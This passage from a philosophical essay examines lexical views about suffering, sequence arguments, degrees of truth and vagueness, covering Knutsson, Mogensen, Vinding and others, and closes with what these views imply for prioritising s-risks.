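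The two approaches can work together. Take 100 pains graded by intensity, and 99 precisifications that each draw the line between agonising and bearable pain at a different step. On each of them, any amount of agonising pain is worse than any amount of bearable pain, and total intensity decides between pains on the same side of the line. Now let the degree of each comparison be the share of precisifications on which it holds, and apply Knutsson's definition of inferiority to those degrees:

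- The first pain is inferior to the last to degree 1.
- Each pain is inferior to the next to degree 1/99.
- More of the same pain is always worse to degree 1, and so is a graver pain compared with a milder one of equal length.

Every precisification ranks the pains completely and transitively, so the model satisfies F and completeness. It also satisfies T8, because two comparisons that hold on shares p and q of the precisifications must both hold on a share of at least p + q − 1. So for a defender who grants only T8, the neighbour degrees can fall to the lowest level that T8 permits even when the comparisons respond sensibly to quantity, which settles the question left open at the end of the previous section. The model violates T7 and the restricted forms of T5 and T6, so a defender who relies on it has to reject these principles, all of which Knutsson counts as possibly acceptable.

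### Indeterminacy at every quantity

In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) accept that vagueness can block a sequence argument, but argue that blocking it this way has a serious drawback. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a year at pain intensity 62 is worse than ten years at 61. If the comparison becomes determinate when the ten years are increased to a thousand, the critic can build a new sequence using a thousand years. To prevent this, the indeterminacy must be "radical", meaning that for every large enough amount of one pain, it is indeterminate whether that amount is worse than any amount of the other, however large.

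Handfield and Rabinowicz find radical indeterminacy hard to accept for two reasons, which Andersson quotes. The first is that a large enough difference in duration might always overwhelm an indeterminacy that comes from a vague threshold of intensity. The second is that a break between very similar harms is counterintuitive even if its location is indeterminate. Andersson replies to the first that Handfield and Rabinowicz admit to having no robust intuitions about whether duration must overwhelm the indeterminacy. The second, Andersson argues, shows only that every way out of a sequence argument has some counterintuitive result. Andersson concludes that anyone who finds it too hard to give up transitivity should accept radical indeterminacy.

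Knutsson does not discuss radical indeterminacy, but his Appendix H model appears to have the corresponding feature. Once the b2-objects outnumber the b1-objects, the sentence "these b1-objects are worse than those b2-objects" is neither completely true nor completely false, and its degree of truth stays above 1/4 however many b2-objects there are.

This is an inference from the formula, and it seems to hold more widely. If b1 is inferior to b2 to a degree strictly between 0 and 1, then by the definition of inferiority, some amount of b1 is worse than every amount of b2 to a degree that stays above a fixed positive number, but no amount of b1 is worse than every amount of b2 to a degree that stays arbitrarily close to 1. If larger amounts of b2 never make "worse than" truer, that amount of b1 is therefore worse than any sufficiently large amount of b2 to an intermediate degree. A defender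 who replaces a full break with partial ones has to accept this, whether or not the degrees come from vagueness.

How serious a problem this is depends on the degrees of truth. A critic who is certain that a billion years at intensity 61 are worse than a year at 62 will object to any positive degree for the opposite verdict. But 1/99, the degree in the model with 100 pains, is much easier to accept than the 1/4 or more in Appendix H.

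Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reach a similar structure without vagueness. On their view, A is better than B if every permissible preference ordering puts A above B, and "almost better" if nearly all of them do. They illustrate why "almost better" is not transitive with four options and three orderings, listed from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
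- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3, yet all three rank 1 above 4. If the same method is applied to 100 options, 98 of 99 orderings favor the later option at each step, yet the first option is still better than the last. On this account, sequence arguments seem convincing because we mistake "almost better" for "better".

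Hájek and Rabinowicz note that a supervaluationist could adopt their model by reading the orderings as precisifications. They themselves hold that when permissible orderings of two options disagree, the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If quality thresholds lie at different steps in different orderings, some neighbours in the sequence stay incommensurable however large one of them becomes, which is the counterpart of radical indeterminacy. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, however, argue that no objects are incomparable in value. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to one set of their arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*.

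## What follows for suffering-focused ethics and s-risk priorities

### From worse bads to bads that no good can outweigh

In a 2024 introduction, Knutsson and Magnus Vinding describe suffering-focused ethics as the family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. Knutsson presents one way to reach such a view in the 2016 essay. If some torture is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it, then a future containing that torture is bad however much happiness it contains. Jamie Mayerfeld, for example, holds that lifelong bliss for any number of people cannot counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person.

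A lexical view about bads alone does not imply that happiness cannot outweigh torture. Someone who holds it but thinks that enough happiness makes up for torture would put torture first among the things to prevent, but might still welcome a vast happy population even if it involved some torture. When Knutsson extends the 2021 paper's points to comparisons between bads and goods, he means that the same logical questions arise there, not that one lexical view implies the other.

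Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows what one would have to add. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, does not endorse the argument's conclusion and wants to find out what rejecting it costs. The argument has two main premises:

- The torture premise: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
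- The outweighing premise: for any group of good lives, and any kind of life not worth living, adding the good lives together with enough of the bad ones makes the outcome worse.

It also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive and separable. Separability means that adding the same people to two outcomes never changes how they compare.

1. Let m be the number of tortured lives in the torture premise, and take any group of blissful lives.
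2. By the outweighing premise, there is a number n such that adding the blissful lives and n barely bad lives makes the world worse.
3. By the torture premise, m tortured lives are worse than those n barely bad lives. By separability, replacing the n lives with the m lives makes the outcome worse still.
4. By transitivity, adding the blissful lives and m tortured lives makes the world worse. Since m did not depend on the blissful lives, no number of them can make up for m tortured lives.

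If we also assume completeness, Mogensen can reduce m to one through the same kind of one-at-a-time replacement that Cato uses to turn the weak form of a lexical view into the strong form.

The torture premise is a lexical view about bads, so it is open to sequence arguments. Suppose a defender retreats to claiming only that it is true to degree 0.95. Mogensen works in classical logic, but the proof carries over if the other premises are completely true, condition F and completeness hold, and adding the same people to both sides leaves truth degrees unchanged. The original world is then at least as good as the world in step 2 to degree 1. If the world in step 4 were at least as good as the original to a degree above 0.05, then by T4, T5 or T8 it would also be at least as good as the world in step 2 to a degree above 0.05. A torture premise that is true to degree 0.95 rules that out. So it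 is true to at least degree 0.95 that no number of blissful lives can make up for enough tortured ones.

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of this conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. Raising the threshold does not help much. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10^28, so even a threshold of ten billion tortured lives would be reached if one life in 10^18 were tortured. Mogensen allows that we could instead require suffering so extreme that perhaps no one will ever experience it. Ranking outcomes also does not settle what we should do, because we may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

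Some people find the conclusion plausible on its own. In a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens walk away. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child, not because no happiness could outweigh the misery. Mogensen would no longer share the reaction if the child lived in a distant country and the misery did not produce the city's happiness, but rescuing the child would still destroy that happiness. Mayerfeld has the same intuition about a similar case even after that kind of change.

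Giving up completeness leaves the four steps above intact. Mogensen thinks it is more promising to give up the outweighing premise. One view that does so assigns each life two numbers. The first, which takes priority, measures deep goods such as autonomy, and the second measures trivial goods and bads. A life only just not worth living has a zero for the first number, so no quantity of such lives outweighs one that is good in the ways that matter most. The choice of view affects how good we judge the world to be today, since huge numbers of wild animals and farmed chickens may have lives that are only just not worth living. But this view is also lexical, though in favour of goods, so sequence arguments apply to it too.

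### Knutsson's own position

In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) reaches a suffering-focused view more directly, by denying that anything has positive value in itself. Knutsson also holds that feeling better is a matter of having fewer problems and that an empty world is the best possible world. In an essay on population ethics, Knutsson (2024) adds that positive welfare can never counterbalance anyone's ill-being, because there is no positive welfare.

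This position does not depend on lexicality. If nothing has positive value, happiness cannot outweigh even a headache, so there is no point in a sequence of increasingly severe bads at which goods stop being able to outweigh them. A sequence argument that relies on such a point therefore does not apply. Knutsson also accepts that the best population size is zero, a verdict close to the one that Mogensen considers a drawback.

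This view has the unwelcome implication that one small frustration makes an otherwise perfect life worse than no life at all. Knutsson quotes an answer from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who compares a perfect life to a full barrel. Taking out one glass of water leaves the barrel only slightly less full, and one frustration likewise makes a life only slightly worse than neutral. This comparison will persuade only those who already think a perfect life is neutral rather than good. Knutsson grants that direct arguments for any moral view, including his own, soon come down to what one finds reasonable.

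Lexicality between bads is less central to Knutsson's thinking. He found it plausible in 2016, and in 2024 he still does not hold that all bads can be traded off against one another. But he calls the simple view that they can be "acceptable enough" and doubts that the choice makes much practical difference. In the 2016 essay he also doubts that values can be summed, at least across individuals. That doubt counts against one account of how headaches might add up to something worse than torture, but it does not block the sequence argument, which uses only comparisons.

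Knutsson praises a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties, but he does not apply this structure to moral principles. In his view, an act that reduces slightly more suffering than the alternatives may still be wrong if it is manipulative, so reducing extreme suffering is the most important priority but does not override everything else. The 2021 paper left open how to interpret degrees of truth. In the 2023 essay, he says he would interpret them as degrees of agreement with a value statement, not degrees of confidence that it is true.

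### Vinding's two replies

People who do believe in positive value need some way to defend a threshold. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, replies to the claim that a lexical view requires a step at which a single instance of one bad is worse than any amount of its neighbour. Let e be a second of torturous suffering and e′ a second of stubbing one's toe hard. Suppose that three e-objects are worse than any number of e′-objects, but that one or two are not. Vinding then considers this sequence:

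one e′-object, one e-object, two e-objects, three e-objects.

The last member of the sequence is worse than any number of the first, but no member is strongly inferior to its neighbour. Enough toe-stubbing outweighs one second of torment, three separate seconds of torment outweigh a pair, and two pairs outweigh a triple.

The critic's chain of exchanges fails because the amount of torment grows with each exchange. We can trade three seconds of torment for two pairs of seconds, four in total, and then trade those for five single seconds. Toe-stubbing would then have to outweigh five seconds of torment, but by assumption it cannot outweigh even three.

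Vinding's example answers critics who say that a strong break is unavoidable, but he stipulates a weak break between e and e′. Given completeness and transitivity, adding intermediate pains between the two would only move this weak break, which is the kind that Knutsson assumes in his paper we should avoid. Mogensen's step from m tortured lives to one is also a problem for Vinding, who must reject completeness, transitivity or separability to block it. In one of Vinding's illustrations, the total badness of mildly bad lives levels off as their number grows, which violates separability.

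Vinding's other illustrations help explain why a weak break might exist. Three methods of torture used together might produce unbearable suffering that none of them would produce alone, however long it lasted. This idea is central to Vinding's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020), which discusses a sequence adapted from the writer Brian Tomasik. The sequence begins with a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius, continues with ten days at 490 degrees and a hundred at 480, and ends with 10^45 days at 50 degrees. Vinding objects that this conflates a stimulus with an experience. Long exposure to 50 degrees would eventually become much worse than uncomfortable, so the last step is more than a great many mildly unpleasant moments.

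Vinding considers a view that puts the threshold at suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. This point depends on the person's whole state of mind, so no particular temperature or duration marks it. The inability to consent plausibly comes in degrees, so suffering need not change abruptly from wholly bearable to wholly unbearable.

The ability to consent gives Knutsson's truth degrees something definite to measure, but a gradual threshold does not by itself make the sequence argument invalid. If a critic may use restricted product transitivity, and unbearable suffering is inferior to mild discomfort to degree 1, then there is a full break between two neighbours in the sequence, however slowly the ability to consent fades. A defender of the lexical view still has to dispute restricted product transitivity.

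### A slightly worse pain and a vastly better world

Another objection applies to any view on which goods can outweigh some suffering but not the worst. Suppose one outcome contains the most intense suffering that goods can outweigh, and a happy population large enough to outweigh it. A second outcome contains slightly worse suffering, the mildest that no good can outweigh, and a population a billion times better off. On such a view, the first outcome is better, and would still be better if the benefits in the second were multiplied by another billion, even though the difference in suffering is tiny.

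Truth degrees can soften this result. The model has 100 graded pains and 99 ways of drawing the line between bearable and agonising pain. For each way of drawing the line, we can rank outcomes first by how many people are in agonising pain, and then by the total balance of happiness and pain. It is then true to degree 1 that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst pain. But any two neighbouring pains fall on different sides of the line in only one of the 99 cases. In the other 98, enough extra happiness makes up for the slight increase in pain. So at every step, it is only 1/99 true that the outcome with the milder pain is better however much happiness we add to the other.

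The model again violates product transitivity. At each of the 99 steps, it is 98/99 true that enough happiness makes up for the increase in pain. Product transitivity would then make it at least 0.36 true that enough happiness makes up for the whole increase from the mildest pain to the worst, but in the model this is completely false.

Another defect of the ranking is that two people in barely agonising pain count as worse than one person in the worst pain, because intensity above the line only breaks ties. If we let intensity above the line count before happiness, the objection applies in full again. It is then completely true that no happiness can make up for the step from the second-worst pain to the worst, because the worst pain is above the line wherever we draw it. Degrees of truth therefore help a defender who lets happiness compensate for small differences between agonising pains,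 but not one who gives every reduction in agony priority over all happiness.

A critic can also replace the small increase in intensity with a small increase in probability, such as a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst pain. If a lexical view extends to risks in the simplest way, no amount of happiness justifies even that chance. Vagueness about where agony begins does not answer this objection, because the worst pain clearly counts as agony. Mogensen cites Michael Huemer's argument that lexical views cannot deal with risk without absurdity, but sets it aside as a problem for the torture premise itself.

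### From a lexical view to priorities about s-risks

In the 2024 essay, Knutsson describes s-risks as "risks of astronomical suffering". A lexical view does not by itself show that reducing s-risks should come first, because that conclusion also depends on three other questions.

1. Amount. The suffering at stake has to exceed the threshold. If the threshold is a single tortured life, s-risks exceed it easily, but so does suffering that is happening now. If it is ten billion tortured lives, it may single out s-risks, but the defender must then explain why nine billion would not have the same priority.
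2. Probability. If every reduction in the chance of such suffering outranks all lesser concerns, then lesser concerns almost never count, since nearly any act might change that chance slightly. If we ignore very small probabilities instead, we may end up ignoring some s-risks.
3. Tractability. There has to be something that people can do about the risk, and it has to achieve more than the same effort would achieve against extreme suffering today.

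Lexicality offers little help with the third matter, because both options concern extreme suffering. Suppose, hypothetically, that one project will certainly spare 1,000 people a life of torture, while another will reduce the chance of 10^15 such lives by one in a billion. The second spares a million people in expectation, which is a reason to prefer it. But that reason comes from multiplying numbers of lives by probabilities, and someone who thinks that enough headaches can be worse than torture can make the same calculation.

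The scale of the suffering can therefore be a reason to prioritise s-risks even without a lexical view. A lexical view matters more when the alternative to reducing s-risks is creating something good. If happiness can outweigh torture, a large enough chance of a vast happy civilisation in space might justify some risk of astronomical suffering. Someone who thinks no good can outweigh torture will reject that trade, and so will someone who, like Knutsson, thinks nothing has positive value.

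Knutsson notes some work on whether to focus on s-risks and how best to reduce them, but knows of no research on which particular behaviours related to them are morally right or permissible. He suggests that such research could draw on expertise in international conflicts, biotechnology and the regulation of space.

The theorems in the 2021 paper also don't provide a rule for acting on a value claim that is true to degree 0.95. A degree of truth is not a probability, so the usual rules for decisions under risk do not directly apply. Multiplying the weight of extreme suffering by 0.95, or even by 0.05, would not change its priority over lesser concerns, because any positive fraction of a lexical priority still outranks them. We could decide to act only on claims that are true to degree 0.9 or more, but that would bring back the kind of sharp boundary that truth degrees were supposed to remove.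 Knutsson prefers to weigh moral considerations case by case, which would allow someone to treat the claim as a very strong reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. Extreme suffering would then no longer have strict priority in decisions.
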